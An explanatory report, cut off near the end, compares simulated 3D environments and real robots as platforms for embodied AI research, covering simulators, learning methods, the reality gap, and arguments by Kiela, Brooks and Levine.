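# Simulated 3D environments or real robots as research platforms for general intelligence

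## What a simulated 3D environment is and how researchers use one

A simulated 3D environment, or virtual world, is a program that stores the state of a three-dimensional scene, updates it when an agent acts, and returns what the agent senses. An agent is any program that receives observations and chooses actions. Researchers use these environments to train and test agents that move about, handle objects and follow instructions. Some hope the work will lead to general intelligence, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody prepared the agent for. The alternative is to do the same research on physical robots.

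The field that covers both simulated environments and real robots is called embodied AI. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the study of intelligent systems with a physical or virtual embodiment, so a software body counts. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created the ImageNet image collection, emphasizes the need to interact with one's surroundings, saying in Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* that "The meaning of embodiment is not the body itself". Akshara Rai, a research scientist at Meta, says in Freethink's *Does AI need a “body” to become truly intelligent?* that AI without a physical body "can never be truly intelligent". Meta still develops a widely used simulator, because an untrained program controlling a real machine can wreck it.

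Simulation is faster, cheaper and safer than using a robot, but what an agent learns there may not hold in the physical world. Some researchers still prefer to start in virtual worlds. Others prefer to gather experience on real robots from the start, and a newer group builds simulators from real-world recordings.

### One step of the loop

A simulated robot in a simulated kitchen might be given the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". The program stores the scene as a list of numbers, including the position and tilt of the cup, the angle of each robot joint, and how fast everything is moving. At each step, the physics engine uses these numbers and the robot's latest action to work out which bodies touch and what forces result, then moves the scene forward by a small fraction of a second. The renderer then draws the image that the robot's camera would record. The agent receives this image,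 the text of the instruction, and perhaps some joint readings. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns these observations into the next action, and the loop repeats. During training, the learning algorithm also uses a reward or a demonstration to correct the policy.

AI2-THOR, a household simulator from the Allen Institute for AI, follows this scheme almost exactly. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game engine that carries out one command, takes a screenshot, and sends it to the agent along with the current state of the objects in the room. The engine then waits, and nothing in the room moves until the next command arrives.

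A simulator can pause while an agent reasons, but a real kitchen keeps changing, and this difference affects results. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write and run programs) 54 simulated robot tasks in two versions, one that paused while the agent reasoned and one that kept running. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 23 of the paused tasks and 17 of the running ones.

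An agent normally can't see the whole scene. The cup may be behind a cereal box or in the next room. Researchers call this partial observability, and it means the latest image is often not enough to act on. Batra and colleagues therefore express the policy as a probability distribution over the next action, given the goal and all earlier observations and actions. A simulator stores the cup's exact position, so the experimenter can give it to the agent, and can also let the agent restart a task. A real robot that drops a cup has neither advantage. Wang and colleagues measured how much these advantages help. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of 391 tasks with sensors only and, by default, no restarts. It solved 77% of the same tasks with the full state and unlimited restarts, and the restarts helped more than the exact object positions did.

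### How the agent learns

In reinforcement learning the agent improves by trial and error. A designer writes down a reward, say 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 at every other step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over many attempts. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the attempt ends once the cup is in place. A policy that always shelves the cup at step 100 has a return of about 0.37, and one that takes 200 steps has about 0.13, so the algorithm favours the quicker policy. Training is hard to start because an untrained policy moves erratically, never shelves the cup and scores zero every time, so the algorithm has no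 differences in reward to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, such as moving the gripper nearer to the cup.

Imitation learning avoids random trial and error. Somebody demonstrates the task, often by teleoperation (steering the robot remotely), and the policy learns to choose the action the demonstrator chose in the same situation. In a simulator the demonstrator can also be a hand-written program.

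*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) compared imitation learning and reinforcement learning on one task in AI2-THOR. The agent saw the room's current and target states side by side and had to restore between one and five objects. With the same network, imitation learning restored every object in 8.2% of the training cases and reinforcement learning in 1.4%. In new rooms, the rates were 2.8% and 1.1%, compared with 83% for the hand-written program that served as the teacher for imitation learning. Reinforcement learning still did poorly when intermediate rewards were added. Both methods had low success rates, and the results date from 2021, but researchers build simulators to make this kind of comparison.

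### Three kinds of environment

Any simulation leaves out most of the world, and the main families differ in what they leave out.

Game worlds simplify bodies and matter. Malmo, from Microsoft Research, connects agents to the video game Minecraft, where everything consists of large blocks. In DeepMind Lab, agents navigate mazes and similar spaces from a first-person view and collect rewards. Jansen (2021) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* that blocks make it easy to add new objects and interactions but awkward to turn an object by less than 90 degrees. In Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*, Katja Hofmann, who led the Malmo team, argues that the mechanical problems of physical robots can be a distraction and that a virtual world lets researchers work on the intelligence alone. Minecraft also already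 had text chat between players, which is useful for researchers who want an agent that talks to people.

Household and robot simulators aim to be more realistic, though often in only one respect. The first version of AI2-THOR had 120 rooms that artists modelled from photographs, with microwaves that open and bread that slices, but its agent was a capsule 1.8 metres tall with no arms. *TongSIM* (2025) identifies rendering speed as the core advantage of Meta's Habitat. Robot simulators such as MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Isaac family focus on joints and contact. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a framework that adds models of how motors respond and of sensors that report at different rates, and that runs thousands of copies of a scene in parallel on graphics processors. The choice of engine also limits what an agent can practise, since an engine that simulates a cup well may not do the same for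 a dishcloth. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that rigid-body engines suit control and manipulation, whereas deformable objects call for specialised engines.

Learned world models replace hand-written physics with a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows from an action. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, for example, turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore in real time. These models lack a reliable numerical record of the world's state. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who turns a corner in a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower, and Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time. The missing record also affects training. In a hand-written simulator, one line of code can check whether the cup is on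 the shelf, but a model that produces only pictures has no record to check, so the reward has to come from another source.

### What "pick up the cup" asks of the agent

Much of the argument about simulation depends on how much of the action the agent performs and how much the program does for it, which demonstration videos don't show.

In the room-tidying experiment of Weihs and colleagues, picking up a cup was one of 84 possible commands. It worked if the agent was holding nothing, a cup was visible within 1.5 metres, and lifting it would not cause a collision. The cup was then in the agent's possession. Putting it down was even easier. If the correct spot was visible and within 1.5 metres, the program placed the cup exactly there. *OMNI* (2023) used the same simulator but cut the list to 13 commands, and Pickup no longer needed an object's name. If the task mentioned a cup and one was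 in view, the program selected it.

In a game-like simulation, the agent can pick up a cup with a one-word command. Batra and colleagues describe stages between this and a real robot. With what they call a magic pointer, borrowed from video games, the agent aims its view or a cursor at the cup, and the nearest object along that line moves into its grasp. A more demanding version gives the agent a simulated arm that it must steer to the cup, after which anything close enough sticks to the gripper on command. In full physical simulation, the agent commands the joints and the gripper, and the cup rises only if the fingers press on it in the right places and hard enough for friction to hold its weight. Otherwise it slips or tips over, and the agent has to notice and correct. An arm with seven joints and a gripper, commanded 20 times a second, needs 800 numbers for a five-second grasp instead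 of one word.

Batra and colleagues conclude that a method tested with the magic pointer cannot be compared directly with one tested in full physics. They recommend the most realistic option, in which forces move the objects, wherever possible, but accept the abstract versions as a way to isolate part of the problem. Accepting them seems right, because the agents in the room-tidying experiment failed nearly every time even with all the handwork removed, so vision and planning were hard on their own. However, an agent that mastered those 84 commands would not have learned how to grip a cup.

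Robots have also started to accept one-word commands. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that AI agents can call the skills of NVIDIA's robot model GR00T 2 in sequence and recover from errors. A planner that learned on abstract commands can pass them to trained skills like these. How well this works depends on how reliably the skill performs an action such as picking up a cup, which was assumed in the abstract simulator.

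### From 2004 to 2026

Robotics simulators such as Gazebo (2004) and MuJoCo (2012) appeared years before the 3D environments built for AI research. AI researchers began with games. Microsoft made Malmo public in July 2016, and DeepMind released DeepMind Lab on 3 December 2016. Two days later, as Scientific American recounts, OpenAI published Universe, which connected AI programs to dozens of existing games. AI2-THOR followed in 2017, with agents acting in indoor scenes such as kitchens. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robotic hand to manipulate a cube that it had seen only in simulation, and Quanta Magazine dates many roboticists' serious interest in simulators to that result.

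Habitat launched in 2019 with navigation through 3D scans of real homes. Its second version added objects to pick up and drawers to open, and the third, in October 2023, added simulated people. In 2021, Isaac Gym, the predecessor of Isaac Lab, ran the whole reinforcement learning loop on a single graphics processor, which NVIDIA says cut training times from days to hours. Genesis, released in December 2024, simulates rigid bodies, fluids and soft bodies in one engine.

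Most of these robot simulators remain in use. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes MuJoCo as still widely used for rigid-body control and walking. It also covers Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, SAPIEN (for objects with moving parts, such as cabinets), Habitat, Genesis and the newer physics engine Newton. Isaac Lab 3.0, which Docca presented in November 2026, lets researchers switch between Newton and NVIDIA's older PhysX engine and can model cables and cloth. Docca also describes attention shifting from walking to finer work, such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Learned world models are also reaching the public. Genie 4 debuted on 27 October 2026, and three weeks later Rivas and Kumar (2026), in *Genie 4 is now available*, announced access for subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan.

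### Carrying over a policy, and carrying over a conclusion

Researchers bring two sorts of thing back from a simulator, and either can fail to hold in the physical world.

One product of a simulated environment is a trained policy. An engineer copies the network onto a physical robot and tests it on a task such as putting a cup on a shelf. The policy may well do worse than it did in simulation. Researchers use "reality gap" for both this shortfall and the mismatches between simulation and reality that cause it.

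The other is a conclusion, such as "method A beats method B". The room-tidying experiment can be useful even if nobody installs its network on a robot. A robotics laboratory could read the result, choose imitation learning, and train a network from scratch on its own robot. It would then be assuming that the ranking also holds for a real robot, which can't pick up a cup with a single command.

The conclusion about which of two methods is better can hold on a real robot even when the policies transfer badly from simulation, and it can fail when they transfer better. Suppose method A succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and method B 80%. If they succeed 45% and 40% of the time on the robot, both policies have transferred badly, but A is still better. If they succeed 60% and 75% of the time, both policies do better than in the first case, but the conclusion that A is better is wrong.

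Comparisons between models can change even within a simulator, depending on the rules. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 59% of the tasks and Gemini 4 Argon 43% when they had full state and unlimited restarts. Under the realistic rules, they solved 25% and 24%. The lead fell from 16 percentage points to 1, though this comparison is rough because the task sets overlap but are not identical. In *RoboDojo brings bimanual tasks to Isaac Lab*, O’Shei (2026) accordingly proposes judging a new set of simulated two-arm tasks by how closely its ranking of policies matches their success with physical objects.

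The researcher's goal determines which failure matters more. A company that wants a robot to put cups on shelves needs the policy to work on the real robot. Someone who studies general intelligence in Minecraft has no use for a Minecraft policy on a robot, and relies almost entirely on the conclusions holding outside the game.

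## The case for starting in virtual worlds

*Virtual Embodiment* (2016), a short position paper by Douwe Kiela and colleagues, makes one of the clearest arguments for starting in virtual worlds, and that argument is about language rather than robots. The paper recommends virtual worlds, particularly video games, as a long-term route to general intelligence.

### Why words need a world

Kiela and colleagues begin with the grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary would find every unknown word defined by other unknown words. On this view, the language programs of 2016 had the same problem, because they inferred a word's meaning from the words that tended to appear near it. People can also draw on what they have seen, touched and done. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (2021) describes a broader version of the idea, the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that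 intelligence arises from interacting with an environment through sensing and moving.

Adding pictures solves only part of the problem. A photograph doesn't show change over time, and a learner can't push or pick up the things in a video. Children, by contrast, learn basic language by interacting with what is around them. Kiela and colleagues would teach a machine what "bumping into a wall" means by having it repeatedly bump into walls.

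Robots gather training examples slowly. Deep learning systems in 2016 needed millions of examples for narrow tasks that people find trivial. If each example is a ten-second attempt by a robot, three million attempts take almost a year without a break, and a hundred such skills take about 95 years. This calculation is only an illustration, but Kiela and colleagues also guess that a robot would need much longer than a human lifetime to acquire extensive language. They "conjecture" that the limit is much weaker for virtual agents, but offer no measurements. *Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also calls training on physical robots slow, expensive and sometimes impractical.

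The evidence about meaning comes from people, who learned their words in the physical world, so it doesn't by itself show that a simulated world would do as well. In *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) argue that a thinking agent must have sensory and motor representations that it treats as coming from outside itself, and must try to explain them with a model of an outside world. In their account, that world doesn't have to be physical, and even a brain in a vat could have meaningful thoughts. They exclude large language models, which in their view don't treat text as something anybody meant to say. Other philosophers disagree with this account. David Chalmers, whom they cite, holds that a mind might need no senses at all.

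### The five advantages

Kiela and colleagues list five advantages of virtual worlds, two of which concern difficulty. First, a designer can put an agent in an empty room and add furniture, doors and other agents as it improves, so progress comes in steps that researchers can understand. Second, the complexity of the world limits what an agent can achieve in it, so a laboratory can start with the agents it has and keep the work challenging for decades by making the world more complex. *Project Malmo*, the abstract of a conference demonstration of the Minecraft platform Malmo, likewise calls for environments whose challenges get harder as technology progresses.

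Google DeepMind now proposes to generate those harder worlds. The abstract of its conference keynote *Genie 3* promises "an unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments for training agents. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one. That is a fair reply to claims about the generator's own intelligence, but it matters less for the use Kiela and colleagues had in mind, since an agent might learn a good deal in a generated world even if the generator understands nothing.

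The third advantage is rapid iteration. Researchers can change a setting, rerun the experiment and soon see the result. When Microsoft released Malmo to the public, it added a way to run Minecraft faster than its normal pace (Linn, 2016, *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research*).

Virtual agents can also practise with one another, so nobody has to supervise each step. This has been only partly true in practice. DeepMind's best-known project of this kind began with about two years' worth of recorded interaction between people. Most of the training data for SIMA 2, the company's 2025 game-playing agent, also consists of recordings of people, although the agent can then practise in new games without such recordings.

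The last advantage is ethical testing. Researchers can study how an agent behaves towards others while it cannot do immediate physical damage. According to Microsoft's March 2016 announcement, *Project Malmo*, Katja Hofmann of the Malmo team had faced a related problem in her earlier work on search engines, where it was hard to test ideas on a live product because millions of people relied on it to work predictably. This advantage depends on the lessons carrying over, because good behaviour in a closed world is weaker evidence about how an agent will behave in an open one.

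Kiela and colleagues want the virtual world to be a multiplayer game that people enjoy for its own sake, so that players keep coming back and the agents learn from them without anyone deliberately teaching. People and programs would both control characters, and the rules would slightly favor people, so that a program couldn't win through superior memory and could learn from its opponents. They knew of no game that met all their conditions.

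### A scale from Type 0 to Type 5

Kiela and colleagues propose six types of embodiment for tracking progress, modelled on the Kardashev scale for ranking civilisations. The types apply to both physical and virtual worlds. The cup examples in the table are illustrations added for this report.

| Type | What the agents face | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic interactions, with full or limited access to the world's true state and no need to communicate | The program supplies the cup's coordinates |
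| 1 | No access to the state; agents may tell one another what they know | An agent looks for the cup, or hears from another that it is next door |
| 2 | Planning, strategy and conclusions that new facts can overturn; agents have to share knowledge | The cup should be in the cupboard, but the cupboard is empty, so the agent thinks again |
| 3 | Chance events and several senses; agents have to share plans as well as knowledge | The cup sometimes slips, so two agents agree who will steady the tray |
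| 4 | Several weighted goals, which depend on the state of the world and on current plans | Putting the cup away competes with saving battery power |
| 5 | All of these together, with sophisticated long-range strategies | Several agents run the kitchen and argue about how to do it |

Type 5 corresponds to what animals and people do in the physical world. In 2016 most work had not gone beyond Type 1.

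The features that the scale ranks don't always appear in that order. *菜就多练？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes an experiment that Google DeepMind published in October 2026, in which four Gemini 4 Argon agents finished Minecraft by writing their own programs. The agents divided up the work over the game's chat and changed roles during the game, which resembles Type 3. But a software tool gave each agent its position, health and inventory, and that kind of access belongs to Type 0.

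The types also leave out manual skill, such as dealing with grip, friction and weight, so an agent could in principle reach Type 5 in a world where "pick up the cup" is a single command. That makes sense if the aim is to learn what words mean and how to plan with others, but manual skill is a large part of what a robot needs to clear a table.

### From position paper to laboratory

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built a research programme on a similar idea. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the group's goal of creating agents that can perceive and handle things, understand and produce language, and respond capably to general requests. The group studies these abilities together because, it argues, evolution in large social groups favoured the social and linguistic abilities that make up much of human intelligence. Studying thought apart from action and conversation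 would therefore leave out much of that intelligence.

The group says it may eventually hope to work with physical robots. It chose a virtual room for now because it could study perception, control and language at once without the technical difficulties of hardware. It called such rooms "an ideal testing ground" for algorithms, network designs and ways of evaluating agents.

The group's room, the Playroom, contains toys, furniture and household objects whose positions change between episodes. Its L-shaped layout hides some of them. The group concedes that the room is simple compared with the real world, but argues that simple parts combine into a great many situations. Ten kinds of toy, ten colours and ten places to put things, for instance, allow a thousand requests of the form "put the red duck on the bed". The agent moves, looks around and grabs or drops objects with a single action, so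 the simulation omits most of the work of gripping as well as the hardware.

A virtual room also makes it easier for an agent to learn from people, which the group considered essential. In the Playroom, one person types a request and another carries it out with a mouse and keyboard. The agent uses much the same controls, so it can copy what the second person did. Recording the same material on a robot would require somebody to steer the machine through every task. The group rejected starting with human rewards for good behaviour because an untrained agent succeeds too rarely. If it carries out an instruction correctly once in a thousand tries, an evaluator has to watch about a thousand episodes before there is a success to reward. At 55 seconds each, the average length of the recorded episodes between people, that would take about 15 hours. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* therefore starts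 with imitation and leaves human rewards until the agent succeeds often enough for them to be informative.

Hofmann argues for Malmo on more practical grounds. In March 2016 five computer scientists in New York were trying to get a Minecraft character to learn to climb a hill without first being told that this was the goal. The character kept falling into rivers and lava pits. Microsoft points out that a real robot would need repair or replacement each time it fell into a river. Hofmann had also grown frustrated with platforms based on simpler games. Minecraft lets players explore, build and cooperate, and she valued it because researchers could make games in it that "stretch beyond current abilities". *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) says the larger purpose is to support flexible agents that learn to solve diverse tasks.

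She also shares Kiela and colleagues' worry about language. She told Linn that speech recognition programs find statistical patterns in words with "no connection to any experience".

By 2025, researchers could start with language models that already conversed and reasoned. *SIMA 2* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind's SIMA team, argues that such models remain passive because they learned from fixed collections of data rather than from the results of their own actions. The team therefore put a Gemini model into many different 3D games, where it sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse as a person would. The team chose commercial games over a robot simulator, arguing that a physics simulator's complexity is limited by how much realism its builders can put in, whereas open-world games already demand a broad range of skills.

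Google DeepMind presents this work as a path to virtual "and, eventually, physical worlds". The accompanying announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), lists navigation, tool use and working with others as building blocks for future physical assistants. It also reports that the agent has a short memory and still struggles with very long tasks, precise low-level actions and reliable understanding of complex 3D scenes.

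### The argument in numbered premises

These authors differ in emphasis, but their case fits into six premises:

1. An agent needs experience of perceiving and acting to reach general intelligence. This is empirical.
2. Experience in a virtual world can be experience of the right kind. This is partly a philosophical claim about meaning and partly empirical.
3. Such experience is much cheaper to get in simulation than on robots. This is empirical.
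4. The hard problems of intelligence survive the simplification. This is empirical.
5. What researchers learn in virtual worlds carries over to the physical world. This is empirical.
6. If two routes teach the same lessons, researchers should take the cheaper one first. This is a judgement about strategy.

Therefore, research on general intelligence should start in virtual worlds.

The conclusion follows if all six premises are true, but different opponents will dispute different premises. The need for experience counts against learning from text alone, but gives no reason to prefer a simulator to a robot. Someone impressed by what language models do without bodies will dispute it. A roboticist may fully accept it but object that easily collected experience has little value if the simulator leaves out the hard problems or the lessons don't carry over to real robots.

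Kiela and colleagues call embodiment essential for human-level language, but the argument for virtual worlds does not depend on so strong a claim. If embodiment merely helped, virtual worlds could still be worth using, but researchers would have to weigh their cost against that of collecting more text and video.

The claims about cost and about hard problems are in tension. Kiela and colleagues mention the frame problem, which is how a program can work out what an action changes without checking everything it leaves alone. Moving a cup moves the tea inside it but doesn't change the colour of the wall, and a program needs some way to work this out. They say that the difficulty depends on how complicated the world is, so it is "more manageable" in a virtual one. That makes it easier to start, but a method that copes with a hundred facts may fail with a million. They would reply that the world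 can grow. But a richer world costs more to build and run, so some of the saving disappears as the difficulty returns. The argument needs a single simulator that is both cheap enough and hard enough, so it isn't enough to cite one that is cheap and another that is rich.

Some hard problems of the real world remain in simulation. An agent in the Playroom can't see round corners, for example. *SIMA 2* notes that open-world games, much like ordinary life, often provide no clear reward, so researchers have to work out where goals come from and how to recognise success.

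The premise looks much safer for planning, language and navigation than for manual skill. The same paper gives a reason for doubt by citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and legal summaries have proved easier for machines than clearing a dinner table. If that is right, handling objects is among the hardest problems for machines, and a game in which an agent picks things up by pressing a key leaves out most of the difficulty. Hofmann calls the mechanical side of robots a possible distraction. She may be right about broken motors and flat batteries, but it is harder to call deciding how firmly to hold an egg a distraction.

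A virtual world can be useful even if its policies never run on robots, though critics sometimes assume otherwise, because laboratories can also use it to compare learning algorithms. José Hernández-Orallo, who designs tests of machine intelligence, told Linn that researchers often built their own test systems, which made it hard to compare results. A shared Minecraft world lets researchers test their methods on the same task. A robot laboratory can act on the conclusions, however, only if they also hold for robots.

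A failure in a virtual world can be more informative than a success. In a 2016 Nature article reprinted in Scientific American, Hernández-Orallo said that changing a 3D maze's colour was enough to leave a network that had learned it "completely lost". Such networks also couldn't use what they had learned in one maze to get around another. A method that can't cope with repainted walls probably won't cope with a real house, and researchers can learn this without buying a robot. Success in the maze would have been much weaker evidence of how the method would perform in a house. Failures still need careful interpretation, because an agent may fail in a game for lack of something a robot has, such as a sense of touch.

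For some research, it doesn't matter whether the results carry over to robots. Oved and colleagues want to study possible minds in possible worlds, including worlds with different gravity or with objects that change their appearance at arbitrary moments. They ask, for example, whether a mind like ours could learn categories in a world with far fewer regularities. A robot can't help with this because it can only operate in the actual world. The results would have to hold for minds in general, and they leave open whether a simulated mind is a real mind or only a model of one, as a simulated hurricane is only a model of a hurricane.

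The argument supports starting in virtual worlds but doesn't settle how long to stay there. If a world's complexity limits what an agent can learn, the agent will eventually learn all it can from that world, and further practice may only make it better at that particular program. Kiela and colleagues apply their six types to both physical and virtual worlds but don't say at which type an agent should move from virtual to physical.

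## The case for learning from real robots

Researchers who prefer real robots mostly dispute two premises of the case for virtual worlds. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued around 1990 that simplifying the world removes the hard problems of intelligence. Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley, argues that what a model learns in simulation only partly carries over to a real robot. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds robot models from real-world data, so he has a commercial stake in the answer.

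### Brooks's critique

Many early robots built a detailed internal model of the room and planned inside it before moving. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, wandered around the MIT offices collecting soda cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. The hand needed no record of where the can was, so it worked just as well when a person handed the robot a can.

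Brooks's reasoning about what a robot stores also applies to simulators. A simulator is a stored description of the world, and it contains only what someone thought to include.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that picking out the few facts that matter in a scene is a large part of intelligence. A researcher who tells a program that a chair is something people can sit on has already done that work. The agents in the room-tidying experiment had similar help because the simulator computed the grasp for them.

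He also warned that simplified worlds spoil the programs that people develop in them. One part of a program comes to depend on a simplification, say that objects never slip, and the parts connected to it inherit the dependence. When the program finally meets the real world, its builders have to redo all of it. Kiela and colleagues' plan to start agents in a simple virtual world and then enrich it runs straight into this objection. Brooks wanted to start simple too, but with a simple creature in the full world. His robots first learned to avoid obstacles in a real office, then to wander, then to explore. ("Learned" is loose here, because people programmed each layer.)

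In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Brooks considered how to evolve control programs for robots by generating many variants and keeping the best. This takes more trials than a physical robot can easily perform, so simulation was the obvious place to run them. He saw two dangers. The first was that researchers may put great effort into problems that never come up on a physical robot. For example, a simulator that divides the floor into squares needs a rule for when two robots enter the same square at once. The second was that programs that work in simulation may fail completely on the robot because its sensors and motors behave differently. A simulator may return exact distances to the walls, whereas a real sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and never come back. Brooks wanted researchers who used simulators to check their results regularly on real robots.

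Roboticists have a saying, often attributed to Brooks, that simulations are "doomed to succeed". A researcher builds a simulator with only the difficulties they know about, then writes a program that handles them. The program is likely to succeed in simulation whether or not it will work on a real robot, so its success is weak evidence that it will. Suppose a program that will work on the robot succeeds in the simulator 95% of the time, and a program that will fail on the robot succeeds there 90% of the time. A researcher who was 20% confident that a program would work on the robot should be only 21% confident after it succeeds in simulation.

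The saying fits people who test programs in their own simulators. It fits less well when one group builds the simulator and others test agents in it, because those agents often fail. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed most of Wang and colleagues' tasks when it had only its sensors. Even so, those tasks contain only the difficulties that the simulator can represent, which is the limitation Brooks pointed out.

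### Levine's argument about surrogate data

Recordings of real robots are expensive, so researchers look for cheaper training data that resembles them. In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine calls this surrogate data and compares it to a spork, which works poorly as both a spoon and a fork. He discusses three kinds: simulation, video of people, and recordings from hand-held grippers, which a person uses to do the task without a robot.

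Surrogate data helps a robot learn a behaviour only if the behaviour is possible in the surrogate, it works on the real robot, and the model treats the two situations as alike. For example, a person recording a demonstration with a hand-held gripper might reach behind a cereal box for a cup at an angle that a robot arm can't manage, so the robot couldn't copy the movement.

The overlap then shrinks as models improve, because a stronger model is better at telling the surrogate from the real thing. Suppose a cup needs a grip of 4 newtons in the simulator and 6 newtons in reality, and 90% of the training examples are simulated. A model that can tell rendered images from camera images will learn to use 4 newtons when it sees a rendered image and 6 when it sees a camera image. It will hold real cups properly, but it will have learned nothing from the simulated examples about how hard to grip them.

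A researcher might therefore hide the difference, for instance by making the two sets of images look the same. The model must then give one answer for both. If training minimises the squared error, the best single answer is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2 newtons, and the robot drops the cup. The simulated examples still help with whatever is the same in simulation and reality, such as approaching the cup from the side. Levine objects that hiding differences takes away the model's ability to notice what kind of situation it is in, which is what makes a large model useful.

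One reader doubted that this harm is real and suggested that simulators might improve faster than models get at spotting them, and that enough variation in the simulated scenes might reduce the bias a designer introduces. The same reader proposed increasing the share of synthetic data step by step to see whether performance falls. That test would be more informative than the argument from overlap, which shows where surrogate data stops helping but not how soon that happens.

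Another reader, who works on language models, called the essay close to a tautology, because the best thing to train on is obviously the real thing. This reader thought it more useful to ask how much of the real thing a robot needs, since a tennis player can get strong mostly through drills and then move on to real opponents. Someone who appears to be Levine replied cheerfully that many readers found the essay obvious, but about half of them thought it was obviously right and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

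The charge of tautology is fair for the title claim but not for the whole essay, which also claims that surrogate data should become less useful as models get stronger. That claim isn't obvious and could turn out to be false. The objection about quantity is harder to answer, and the essay doesn't give a number.

### The student pilot

In September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised an apparent counterexample with Levine in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He suggested that since pilots and racing drivers learn in simulators, robots might too, once they are smart enough to notice which parts of a simulation resemble real life.

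Levine answered that a student pilot uses the simulator with the aim of flying a real aircraft, knowing that a test is coming and, after it, a few hundred passengers. Ordinary training gives a model no such aim. The model receives examples from several domains and has to master each of them. Levine compared this to somebody who plays a flying game to win and later has to fly a real plane. The game has some use, but the player hasn't practised as a pilot would.

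Patel suggested scoring practice in simulation by how much it improves performance on the real task. Levine replied that every such scheme depends on being able to train for the real task in the first place. Computing the score requires data on real performance.

Patel also asked about a distant future in which advanced AI systems rehearse skills that nobody has ever practised, such as building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy. Levine said that the experience a system makes up for itself lets it rehearse and compare options, but doesn't teach it more about the world. Information theory has a theorem of the same shape, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the world, D the data a system has collected, and S the simulated experience it generates from D alone. Then

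I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the data contain nothing about how a cup slides on a wet shelf, no amount of simulation based on them will supply it.

The theorem limits information, though, and a learner can have all the information it needs and still lack the skill. Chess programs that start with only the rules and train only against themselves play far better than any person. If a simulator has the physics right, a robot could learn most of what it can do by practicing there. A hand-written simulator can also contain facts that the robot never collected, because its programmers know the equations of motion. Levine grants this, but he thinks the best synthetic experience will probably come from learned models, which are trained on real-world data and capture details nobody could write down.

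A robot can learn to walk in simulation. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the robotics company Figure had a virtual copy of its Figure 02 humanoid try to walk millions of times in a physics simulator. When the company installed the resulting controller on the physical robot in 2025, the robot walked. Figure's engineers knew the body they were simulating, and a floor is fairly simple. A kitchen is harder to simulate because it is full of objects whose weight and friction nobody has measured.

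Levine still sees a use for simulation, but he told Patel that the key to using it may, "perhaps ironically", be to get really good at using real data first. Developers of language models now use a lot of synthetic text, and he thinks this works because the models have already learned from a great deal of real text. A robot model that already represents the physical world well could likewise learn useful things from a simulator. On this view, the student pilot benefits from the simulator partly because of some twenty years' experience with real objects.

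Human video provides some evidence for this. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that transfer from human video to robot tasks emerges as its models scale. That supports Levine's claim that a strong foundation makes surrogates more useful, but it seems to conflict with his other claim, that stronger models get less from surrogates because they can detect the differences. Both claims could be true if a strong model detects the differences and also learns how the two domains correspond, but then its ability to tell them apart matters much less.

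Levine also hopes that robot experience will improve AI outside robotics, though he admits to being "extremely biased" about it. He argues that trying to do a task forces a model to pick out what matters in a scene, while a model that only predicts video has to predict everything. He also says that people use physical ideas to think about abstract things, as when they say that a company has momentum. Kiela and colleagues make a similar argument about words, with game characters instead of real robots, and both arguments are still conjectures.

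### What the robot models of 2026 learn from

Language models had the internet to learn from, but no comparable stock of robot recordings exists. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes teleoperation as historically one of the most common ways to make such recordings. These recordings match what the robot can do because they come from the robot itself. However, each hour of recording requires a robot and a person to operate it, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful.

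Data from real robots have distortions of their own. According to The Robot Report, operators can't feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same.

Physical Intelligence released its model π0.7 in April 2026. It is a vision-language-action model, which means that it starts from a model of images and text and then learns to output robot actions. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, list what it learned from:

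- demonstrations on many kinds of robot, in laboratories and in people's homes
- recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures, and of people stepping in to correct them
- public robot datasets
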